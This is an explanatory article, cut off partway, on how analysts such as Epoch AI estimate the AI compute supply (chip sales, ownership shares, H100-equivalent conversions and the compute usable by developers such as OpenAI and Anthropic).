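# Tracking the compute supply behind frontier AI: who holds the chips, who depends on which cloud, and what regions can run themselves

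## What is tracked, and in which units

AI compute tracking uses public evidence to estimate how much computing power exists for artificial intelligence, which companies own it and which companies can use it. This power comes from accelerators, chips built for the huge volume of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research institute Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025. Epoch AI maintains several open databases on the subject. Its figures are estimates because the companies that make, buy and rent accelerators seldom publish exact counts.

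AI developers use accelerators for training and inference. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running very large amounts of data through it. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Most accelerators can do either job, so a developer that uses more of them to serve customers has fewer left for research. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that companies use much of their computing budget on experiments before they begin the final run that produces a released model.

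The number of chips limits training because one run needs thousands of them working together for weeks. Meta, for example, trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the policy think tank IAPS, cites an analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to the use of more chips, about 33% to longer runs and about 27% to better chips.

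The limit is more direct for inference, because each request occupies some share of a chip until the answer is finished. Better software can shrink that share but not eliminate it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a model by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the world could serve. They estimated that supply was growing threefold to fourfold a year and demand roughly tenfold, though the two are hard to compare directly.

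### From a chip design to a developer

The evidence available to outsiders changes at each stage of a chip's life. The GB200, for example, is a GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia also uses the name for a unit that holds two of these GPUs, which often causes miscounts. Nvidia designs the GPU and publishes a data sheet with its peak speed. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, then makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Each 12-inch wafer yields dozens of usable dies.

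Because outsiders cannot count TSMC's wafers, Epoch AI estimates the number by dividing the revenue TSMC reports each quarter for each family of manufacturing processes by an estimated price per wafer. TSMC earned $10.08 billion from the family used for the GB200 in the last quarter of 2025. At about $17,500 a wafer, that is about 576,000 wafers across all customers and products. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer is finished about ten weeks before the accelerators made from it are sold.

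The die also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. Analysts can estimate the whole market by dividing one supplier's memory revenue by its market share. TSMC then joins dies and memory in a single package. It does not disclose its packaging capacity, so estimates rely on industry analysts, who put it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, up from 35,000 to 40,000 a year earlier. Epoch AI dates both the memory and the packaging to about eight weeks before the sale.

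At the point of sale, the main evidence is Nvidia's revenue, which analysts divide by an average price per chip. They can check the result against Nvidia's own statements, but those may use a different unit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped through October 2025, but Epoch AI points out that he was counting dies. Each Blackwell GPU contains two, so the comparable figure was 3 million. The buyer may be a company that assembles servers, and the chips still have to reach a data centre and go into service. CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud, said in 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took "within weeks".

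Large data centres are hard to hide because satellite images show their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Local permits often give the number and size of the generators. Epoch AI uses this evidence to estimate a site's power, then uses the power to estimate how many chips the site holds. The images do not show who is using the chips. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent them under cloud contracts, and the terms for any particular building are often secret. To work out who uses them, outsiders rely on company filings, announcements, press reports of cloud bills and occasional disclosures by developers.

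### Chips sold, owned, usable and committed

A claim about "how much compute" a company has may refer to any of four quantities, which correspond to different points along this chain.

A chip counts as sold once the vendor has delivered it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is meant to count chips that are ready for installation, whether or not they are running yet. When sales are growing fast, the number sold can be much larger than the number running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put cumulative sales at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If chips take one quarter to go into service, about 16 million of those were running. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were, and any developer's share of the world's running capacity is a third larger.

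Owned compute consists of the accelerators on a company's books. When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI credits them to the cloud company. Epoch does not apply strict legal or financial criteria for ownership, because some data centres belong partly to outside investors or serve as collateral for loans.

A developer's usable compute is the chips that are installed, operating and available to it, whoever owns them. It can be far above owned compute, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use. It can also be far below what a parent company owns, since Google DeepMind cannot use the many chips that Google rents out or the ones it uses for search and advertising. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts rented chips as usable even if they stand idle some of the time. It is less clear whether to count chips that a cloud company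 uses to run a developer's model for the cloud's own customers. That choice can change the estimate for OpenAI or Anthropic by around 10–25%.

Committed compute is capacity that a developer has contracted for but not yet received, and it can far exceed usable compute. Meta's $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave, reported in September 2025, averages about $2.3 billion a year through 2031. Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's accounts that Meta was paying at an annual rate of at most $800 million in early 2026.

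These quantities overlap, so adding them together would count some chips more than once. For example, one GPU that CoreWeave owns and OpenAI rents appears in Nvidia's sales, CoreWeave's owned compute and OpenAI's usable compute.

### H100-equivalents, gigawatts and dollars

Analysts need a common unit because accelerators differ so much in speed. The usual choice is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which takes Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, as its yardstick:

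H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

A chip's rating in H100-equivalents (H100e) is its peak speed divided by the H100's peak speed in arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work. Nvidia's data sheets normally list double that H100 speed, but the doubled figure applies only to a special kind of calculation, so analysts halve it. On this scale, a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3 and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66.

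The formula leaves out memory, the connections between chips, and software. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, yet both count as exactly 1 H100e. The omission does limited harm for training, which processes many pieces of data at once, so arithmetic is typically the bottleneck, as Epoch AI notes. During inference, a model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips must read its weights from memory again at each step, so memory speed often limits how fast the model can answer. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that takes memory and communication between chips into account. By that measure, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year. Capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold, so an analyst using H100e alone would have missed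 much of the growth in inference capacity.

Gigawatts are easier to observe, since power and cooling equipment is visible from outside and some companies publish their electrical capacity. But companies do not always specify what their figures cover. According to Epoch AI, the servers in a data centre full of GB200s at peak load draw 1.53 times as much power as the GPUs alone. Network switches and other computing equipment add 14% to that, which gives the IT power. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply the IT power by about 1.4, so the whole building draws about 2.44 times as much as its GPUs. Epoch AI is 90% confident that OpenAI's published gigawatt figures refer to IT power.

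The conversion from gigawatts to H100e starts from the IT power per chip. Servers draw about 1,275 W for each H100 they hold, and the extra 14% brings that to about 1,453 W. At that rate, 1 GW of IT power runs about 690,000 H100s, or 690,000 H100e. A GB200 needs about 2,090 W, so the same gigawatt runs only about 478,000 of them, but each counts as 2.53 H100e, which brings the total to about 1.2 million H100e.

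If a gigawatt figure covers the whole building, the analyst must first divide it by the ratio of building power to IT power. Epoch AI uses a default ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other owners.

| What "1 GW" refers to | H100e if all chips are H100s | H100e if all chips are GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 690,000 | 1,210,000 |
| Whole building, ratio 1.2 | 570,000 | 1,010,000 |
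| Whole building, ratio 1.4 | 490,000 | 860,000 |

One gigawatt can therefore mean anything from 490,000 to 1.2 million H100e, even with only two kinds of chip. A fleet's computing power also grows faster than its electricity use as newer chips are added. These are all peak figures. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of a site's capacity, according to Epoch AI, so an estimate based on metered electricity would be too low.

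Dollars appear in company accounts and press reports more often than either of the other units, and they are the hardest to convert. For construction, Epoch AI uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks and the rest on buildings, land and utilities. Per gigawatt of whole-building power the cost is typically $30 billion. For rented capacity, the calculation is:

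H100e = yearly spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

The amount of compute that $1 billion a year rents depends on the hourly price. In August 2025, an H100 on a three-year contract cost about $1.30 an hour, according to a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis. At that price, $1 billion a year rents about 88,000 H100e. Epoch AI's central estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024 is $1.95 an hour, which gives about 59,000. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs. If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, and $1 billion a year rents only about 25,000 H100e. Longer contracts usually have a lower hourly price, but their headline sums cover more years, so a $10 billion contract over two years represents far more capacity than one over ten.

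### Who uses the figures, and what makes an indicator "leading"

Forecasters use these units to project how fast AI will advance. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, for example, gives its projections in H100e, gigawatts and cost per H100e. Policymakers use the units to weigh export rules. After Chinese buyers reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, the American think tank IFP described the order as roughly the compute of one OpenAI-sized laboratory. Investors want to know which companies will grow, although Epoch AI advises against using its ownership figures to judge a company's assets. Businesses that build products on a developer's models want to know whether that developer will have enough chips to serve them.

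All of them are looking for a leading indicator, a measure that changes before the outcome it is used to predict. The measure is useful only if people can see the change before the outcome occurs. Suppose TSMC completes a wafer in the first week of January, and Nvidia sells a chip made from it in mid-March. TSMC's revenue figures for that quarter come out only after March ends, too late to predict the sale, though they may still help predict when the chip starts running in a data centre.

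An indicator also has to be reliably linked to the outcome it is used to predict. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* calls the construction of large data centres an early, concrete signal of expanding capacity, and sites where land has been cleared do usually end up with working chips. But work on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin paused in January 2025, so anyone relying on the original schedule would have expected the capacity too soon.

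The hardest condition for an indicator to meet is that it adds information beyond the outcome's own history. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April it signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of new capacity. Those contracts will precede any further growth, but they also followed growth that helped pay for them, so an investor who had watched only revenue might have made the same forecast.

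## Counting the chips sold and finding their owners

Epoch AI keeps two datasets on the supply of AI chips. *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips each designer has sold, and *AI Chip Owners* divides those chips among their buyers. Because the second builds on the first, an error in the number of chips sold also distorts the owners' shares.

The procedure for counting chips depends on what each designer publishes. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales dataset, the Nvidia and AMD counts start from reported revenue. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI works back from the accounts of Broadcom, the chip company that supplies them. For Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's chips, it relies on company statements and outside analysts. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Trainium figures. Most of its 90% confidence intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5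 on either side of the central estimate.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Every quarter Nvidia reports its "compute" revenue from data centres separately from its sales of networking equipment. Between 1% and 5% of this is probably software and cloud services. Epoch AI divides the rest among chip models, using what Nvidia's managers say on earnings calls, and then divides by an average price:

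chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share ÷ average price

The quarter from February to April 2025 is a good example because Nvidia gave unusually full details. It sold $4.6 billion of H20s, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, which made up about 13% of compute revenue. Total compute revenue was therefore about $35 billion, or $34 billion after taking off 3% for software and cloud services. Nvidia said that nearly 70% came from its Blackwell generation, or about $23.8 billion. Subtracting the Blackwell and H20 sales leaves about $5.6 billion for the rest of Hopper, the older generation that includes the H100 and H200.

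Epoch AI's price ranges are $33,000–42,000 for a Blackwell GPU in a GB200 system, $22,000–30,000 for a Hopper and $10,000–13,000 for an H20. Prices near the middle of these ranges give about 640,000 Blackwells, 220,000 Hoppers and 400,000 H20s. The table shows how the totals change with the prices or the product mix.

| Assumptions | Chips sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Middle prices, Blackwell 70% of revenue | 1.26 million | 1.90 million |
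| Lowest prices, Blackwell 70% | 1.44 million | 2.15 million |
| Highest prices, Blackwell 70% | 1.11 million | 1.67 million |
| Middle prices, Blackwell 65% | 1.28 million | 1.85 million |
| Middle prices, Blackwell 75% | 1.24 million | 1.95 million |

In this quarter, price matters much more than mix because Nvidia's remarks narrow the mix to a fairly small range. Chip counts can also mislead. The H20 accounts for about a third of the chips in the central case but only 3% of the computing power, since each H20 is worth about 0.15 H100e.

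Prices are hard to establish because Nvidia rarely publishes them and press reports often confuse the price of a chip with that of a server. By one estimate, a complete server with eight H100s sold for about 38% more than the eight GPUs alone. Nvidia sells some complete servers itself, and the extra parts count towards its compute revenue, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro appear to assemble most servers. Epoch AI has no exact figure for this split, so it uses wider price ranges.

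Jensen Huang's totals for sales through October 2025 provide a check on Epoch AI's model. Excluding China, his totals are 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells, counted by GPU rather than by die. The model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

The model's Hopper count agrees with Nvidia's total partly because Epoch AI adjusted the model to match it. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the team found a coding error that had applied higher prices than intended. Correcting it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's total, so the team raised its price assumptions, which returned the count to almost what it had been. The Blackwell count, which is about 15% too low, is therefore a better guide to the method's accuracy. Epoch AI suspects that its Blackwell prices are slightly too high, that Nvidia sold more of the cheaper versions than the model assumes,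 or that the model assigned too much revenue to Hopper.

Estimating AMD's chip sales takes an extra step because the company combines its Instinct accelerators with ordinary server processors in one data centre figure. AMD has said that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but it does not regularly publish the split. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI attributes 40–53% of AMD's $4.34 billion in data centre revenue to Instinct, or roughly $2 billion. If all of that revenue came from the new MI350X at about $23,500 per chip, AMD sold about 85,000 chips. If half of it came from the older MI325X at $15,000, AMD sold about 109,000.

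### Working back from Broadcom's accounts

Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs and buys the finished chips from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Google does not publish how many it buys, so Epoch AI estimates Google's total payments to Broadcom and divides them by an estimated price per chip.

Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year. Its managers have said that custom accelerators bring in 65–70% of its AI revenue and networking products the rest, which puts accelerators at $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the main customer besides Google, reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom that year. It disclosed the figure because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google.

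To estimate a price, Epoch AI adds up what each TPU costs to make, including the logic die, memory, packaging and smaller parts. It then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the selling price that remains after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPUv7 costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make. Google would pay $10,000 per chip if Broadcom's margin were 50%, $12,500 at 60%, and about $14,300 at 65%. Epoch AI's median price estimate is $12,000, which is close to two outside reports, but one research firm put the price at $8,000. At that price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips than at $12,000.

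The last input is the mix of TPU versions, for which Epoch AI depends heavily on conversations with experts. In January 2026, their feedback led it to assume lower margins for Broadcom, which reduced the estimated price of each chip, and an earlier shift in production to newer TPUs. These changes raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5.28% and their estimated computing capacity by 36%.

The lower margins explain little of that 36%. For chips sold after 2023, the middle of the margin range fell from 60% to 57.5%, which cuts the estimated price by about 6% and means the same spending buys about 6% more chips. Epoch AI attributes the jump in capacity to the faster switch to more advanced TPUs such as the v6e. Google pays about $2,700 for the older v5e, which is worth about 0.2 H100e, and about $4,100 for a v6e, worth about 0.93. A billion dollars therefore buys either 370,000 v5es with a capacity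 of 74,000 H100e or 244,000 v6es with about three times that capacity, 226,000 H100e. Because an estimate of TPU numbers can be nearly right while the estimate of capacity is far off, anyone using these figures needs to know which versions the analyst assumed.

Broadcom's accounts have become harder to use since then. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Tan mentions six core customers for AI chips. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes him as saying that shipments were growing for Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue reached $16.7 billion that quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. An analyst must now subtract the spending of several customers to find the part that came from TPUs.

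The newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the capacity of 2 million H100e. Capacity doubled in one quarter while the number of chips grew by about 65%, again because the newer chips are more powerful.

Outside forecasts for the year were higher. The analyst Jon Peddie reported in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* that forecasts of 2026 TPU production had risen from about 2 million to about 4 million. Epoch AI's growth rate implies about 485,000 TPUs in the second quarter. If the first quarter was no higher, Broadcom would have to ship 2.2 million in the last quarter to reach 4 million, but it expects its AI semiconductor revenue to grow by only 30% in that time. Either the forecasts were too high, or they include many chips that Broadcom will not ship until 2027.

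### Company statements and outside estimates

Amazon said in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or running. Epoch AI uses that figure as its estimate for the end of 2025. Its original estimate, published in January, was 2.5 million, and Epoch AI noted in the data that it was "relatively confident" the total exceeded 2 million.

That first estimate started from two data centres built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Epoch AI's analysis of satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that they held about 1 million Trainium2 chips. To get a total, Epoch AI had to estimate how many were elsewhere. It later set out its reasoning in a model that assumes the two sites held 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all those in existence. Those ranges alone allow a total of about 1.35 million to 2.5 million.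 The count at the two sites was a reasonable minimum, and most of the error came from scaling it up. A February 2025 forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley was more accurate. It put TSMC's production of Trainium2s that year at 1.1 million, which matches Epoch AI's revised figure for 2025.

Amazon's statement answers only part of the question. Estimates of how many older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips Amazon added in 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million, though these chips are much weaker than newer ones. Epoch AI left out the new Trainium3 because it had too little evidence.

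Epoch AI bases its Huawei figures on other analysts' estimates. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 653,000 of the stronger 910C, while the investment research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department gave a total of 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI trusts SemiAnalysis more because its work is more detailed, and settles on 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs. That comes to 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

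This interval is too narrow. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, Bernstein's figures come to about 390,000 H100e, well below the bottom of the range. The interval mostly reflects uncertainty about the chips' specifications and small variations around one analyst's count, and doesn't account for the chance that Epoch AI chose the wrong analyst. In its data notes, Epoch AI describes the intervals for Huawei's unit numbers as "relatively unprincipled".

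### Who bought the chips

Assigning owners is simple for chips that a company designs for itself. Epoch AI credits all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google and all Trainiums to Amazon. Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute and have many buyers, so most of the work described in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership dataset concerns them.

Nvidia's annual filings give the revenue shares of its largest customers without naming them. These figures mostly cover direct customers, many of which build servers for someone else. About 20% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest financial year came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, probably including the server maker Foxconn. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data centre revenue from these Taiwanese customers was for end users in the United States and Europe.

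Nvidia's remarks on earnings calls are more useful because they appear to include chips that reach the final buyer through a server maker. For most of 2025 Nvidia attributed about half of its data centre revenue to "large cloud service providers". In the quarter ending in January 2026 it attributed slightly over half to "hyperscalers". Epoch AI takes the first label to cover Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and the second to cover those four plus Meta. On that reading, the earlier figure would have been about 60% with Meta included, so the hyperscalers' share fell even though the reported figures are similar.

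Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts estimated in January 2025 that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google's parent company for 5.6%. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, about twice as many as Meta. Epoch AI averages and rounds these estimates, then converts them to shares of Nvidia's data centre revenue, which was about 88% of the total. That gives Microsoft 21%, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each.

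Capital spending helps test whether these shares still held in 2025. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia purchases would have made up a smaller part of its capital spending than in 2024. That seems unlikely because AI was driving rapid growth in Meta's spending, so Epoch AI raised its share to about 13%. Oracle spent about half as much as Meta, but almost all of it went on equipment because Oracle leases its buildings. Epoch AI therefore estimates that Oracle accounted for 7–8% of Nvidia's sales, more than half of Meta's share. The test is of little use for Google and Amazon, which also spend heavily on their own chips and, in Amazon's case, on warehouses.

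A share of revenue also differs slightly from a share of chips, because the largest buyers pay less. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*, then:

chips per dollar, relative to the market average = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With *h* at 50% and *d* between 5% and 10%, a hyperscaler gets 3–6% more chips per dollar than the average buyer. Microsoft's 21% of revenue therefore corresponds to about 22% of the chips Nvidia sold outside China.

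Epoch AI uses direct evidence for two other large owners, xAI and CoreWeave. For xAI, the AI developer that is now part of SpaceX, it estimates the capacity of the company's data centres in Memphis at about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. This figure can lag behind purchases because it includes only chips that are already running. CoreWeave's filings gave both the number of its GPUs and its power capacity for 2024, but only its power capacity for 2025. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate that CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips waiting for installation. As a check, it calculated that CoreWeave's running GPUs should have earned $4.93 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

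There is much less evidence on AMD's customers. Omdia estimated that in 2024 Meta bought about half of the units sold of AMD's main AI chip, the MI300X, and Microsoft bought about 30%. Epoch AI doubts that two buyers took so much and treats those shares as high estimates. For 2025, it puts Meta's share anywhere from 30% to 60%.

Starting in 2026, crediting every TPU to Google would overstate what Google owns, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUv7s. Broadcom has mentioned 1 GW of TPU compute for Anthropic this year, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly 600,000 chips, or 10–20% of the TPUs that analysts expected for 2026.

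### The hyperscalers' 71%

By this method, the five hyperscalers held 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the same share at about two-thirds, up from roughly 60%. Both versions show a rise, but the revision raised the latest figure by about four points, which is about half the rise since early 2024. A change of a few points between quarters could therefore easily be a product of the method.

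Google is the largest owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it owns around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, while all Chinese companies together own just over 5%. TPUs account for almost 4 million of Google's H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. If everything else stays the same, Google's share ranges from about 21% to 27% across that interval. The estimate of Google's share therefore depends on the assumptions about Broadcom's prices and product mix.

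Comparisons between companies that mainly own Nvidia chips are more certain than their intervals suggest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that each company's interval combines uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold and about the company's share of them. If Nvidia sold more than Epoch AI estimates, all the buyers' totals rise together. Two intervals can therefore overlap even when it is fairly clear which company owns more.

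The ownership figures are also getting old. They end with the fourth quarter of 2025 because data for the next quarter were not final when Epoch AI calculated the shares. Sales figures are more recent, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart that appears to use Epoch AI's data, puts sales in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million H100e. At that growth rate, sales in the first three quarters of 2026 would have added another 22 million H100e, more than the roughly 20 million sold in all previous years. The 71% would then describe less than half of the compute sold to date, and the hyperscalers' share of the rest is unknown. Nvidia reported that other customers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026, which suggests that the hyperscalers' share may have stopped rising.

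Even for 2025, Epoch AI has no full breakdown of who owns roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute, the share held outside the hyperscalers, xAI and CoreWeave. Dozens of specialist AI clouds may hold most of it. Some belongs to "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for national efforts to build AI capacity outside the United States. These projects brought in 15% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025. Tesla has reported owning 120,000 H100e. Smuggled chips add uncertainty because Nvidia's records may list them under another buyer or country.

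Epoch AI also leaves out Meta's MTIA chips and Microsoft's Maia chips, so it slightly understates what those companies own. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIAs, but most were probably older versions with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Epoch AI thinks these chips and all the others it omits, including those from Intel and Cerebras, make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute.

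Coverage of the early years is weaker still. The sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers tracked. Older TPUs and Amazon chips all belonged to hyperscalers, so leaving them out may make their share in early 2024 look too low and the rise since then too large. The missing Nvidia chips had many owners and could shift the figure either way. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract chips that have worn out or been retired, although rapid growth keeps their effect small.

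Few independent counts cover the same ground. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts Nvidia GPUs by owner or operator and separates those already deployed from those being installed or only announced. These GPU counts leave out TPUs, which make up about four-fifths of Google's compute.

A comparison in dollars covers more of the market. *Narrative* (2026), by the semiconductor research firm TechInsights, puts the expected size of the 2025 market for AI processors and accelerator cards at $220 billion. Nvidia's data centre revenue that year was about $200 billion, of which 80–85% was compute. Adding Epoch AI's figures for Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, a little under $40 billion, brings the compute total to about $200 billion to $210 billion. The two estimates are within about 10% of each other, though they may not cover exactly the same products. But both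 probably rely heavily on Nvidia's published revenue, so their agreement is little evidence that Epoch AI used the right prices to convert revenue into chip counts. If its prices were 20% too high, the dollar totals would still match, but the true number of chips would be 20% higher than its estimate.

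## Estimating how much compute each developer can use

Chip ownership is a poor guide to how much compute a developer can use, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Google and Meta give their AI divisions only part of what they own. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Google DeepMind could use only about a third of the computing power Google had bought by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers can use: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI believes these five had more compute than any other developer in 2025 and 2026, but it has not yet covered the Chinese laboratories.

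Each estimate comes from a Monte Carlo model, which draws a value for every uncertain input from a range the researchers consider plausible, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The middle result is the central estimate, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Some of the input ranges are guesses, so the accuracy of the intervals depends on the researchers' judgement.

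### OpenAI, by power and by spending

Of the five developers, only OpenAI has disclosed its electrical capacity over several years. Converting its gigawatts into H100e requires knowing which chips it uses. Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI adds each year has the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold that year, with a short delay for installation. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so older chips stay in its fleet as newer ones arrive.

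The model divides the added power among chip types in proportion to each type's total power draw. Suppose Nvidia sold a million chips that draw 1,500 W each and a million that draw 1,000 W each in one year. If OpenAI added 100 MW that year, the model would assign 60 MW to the 1,500 W chips and 40 MW to the 1,000 W chips.

| End of year | Disclosed power | Central estimate | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
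| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 384,000 H100e | 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,740,000 H100e | 916 |

OpenAI's electrical power grew about 9.5-fold in two years, but its computing capacity grew about 17-fold because newer chips do more work per watt. The 1.3 GW added in 2025 provided more than 1,000 H100e per megawatt, twice the 2023 fleet's average.

The 90% interval for OpenAI's capacity in 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e. Much of the lower part reflects the small chance that OpenAI's figures include cooling and other building loads. In that case, its capacity would be just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low.

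Cloud spending provides a second route. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. These are totals for whole years, and a fast-growing company spends much more in December than in January, so an analyst first has to estimate the rate of spending at the end of the year. If spending grows smoothly, and *g* is the second year's total divided by the first year's, then:

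yearly rate at the end of the first year = second year's total × ln *g* ÷ (*g* − 1)

For OpenAI, *g* is 2.4, which gives a rate of about $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024. If the same growth continued, the rate reached about $24.4 billion a year at the end of 2025. Dividing these rates by the yearly rental price of one H100e gives the compute in H100e. Epoch AI's version of this calculation allows for uneven growth and a range of prices. It gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, with an interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million, which is 6% below the estimate from power.

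The two routes disagree more for the end of 2024. The power-based estimate is 384,000 H100e (276,000–485,000), and the spending-based estimate is about a third higher, at 506,000 (297,000–773,000). If spending grew smoothly, OpenAI was spending at a rate of $10.2 billion a year by the end of 2024, and the higher estimate implies that it paid about $2.30 per H100e-hour. The spending-based estimate would match the lower one if OpenAI had paid about $3, but one-year H100 rentals had already fallen to the low $2s during 2024. The estimates would also match if OpenAI's year-end spending rate had been $7.7 billion, but that is barely above the year's average of $6.8 billion, even though its power capacity tripled during the year.

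Neither explanation is convincing alone, but several smaller errors could add up to the difference. The 0.6 GW figure could be 8% too low from rounding alone, and cloud bills may include costs other than chip rental. Epoch AI relies on the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them itself and converting them takes fewer assumptions. An estimate based only on spending could easily be wrong by a third.

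Two other pieces of evidence fit the 2025 estimate without narrowing it much. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, made public by the journalist Ed Zitron, show total costs of $34 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that close to half of that went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. This is about as much as the reported cloud bill, though OpenAI also had other suppliers and may have paid Microsoft for other things. Nvidia has reported that one "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, accounted for a "meaningful" amount of its revenue through purchases of cloud services. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of all the computing power Nvidia had sold by then.

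### Anthropic and a rival's memo

Anthropic did not publish a comparable series of power figures, so Epoch AI bases its estimate for the end of 2024 on press reports that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing that year and $6.8 billion in 2025. If spending grew smoothly, the yearly rate at the end of 2024 would be about $4 billion. The model assumes that growth came somewhat later, which lowers the rate to $3.6 billion. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, that pays for about 209,000 H100e. If this method overestimates Anthropic's compute as much as it seems to overestimate OpenAI's in the same year, the true figure was closer to 160,000.

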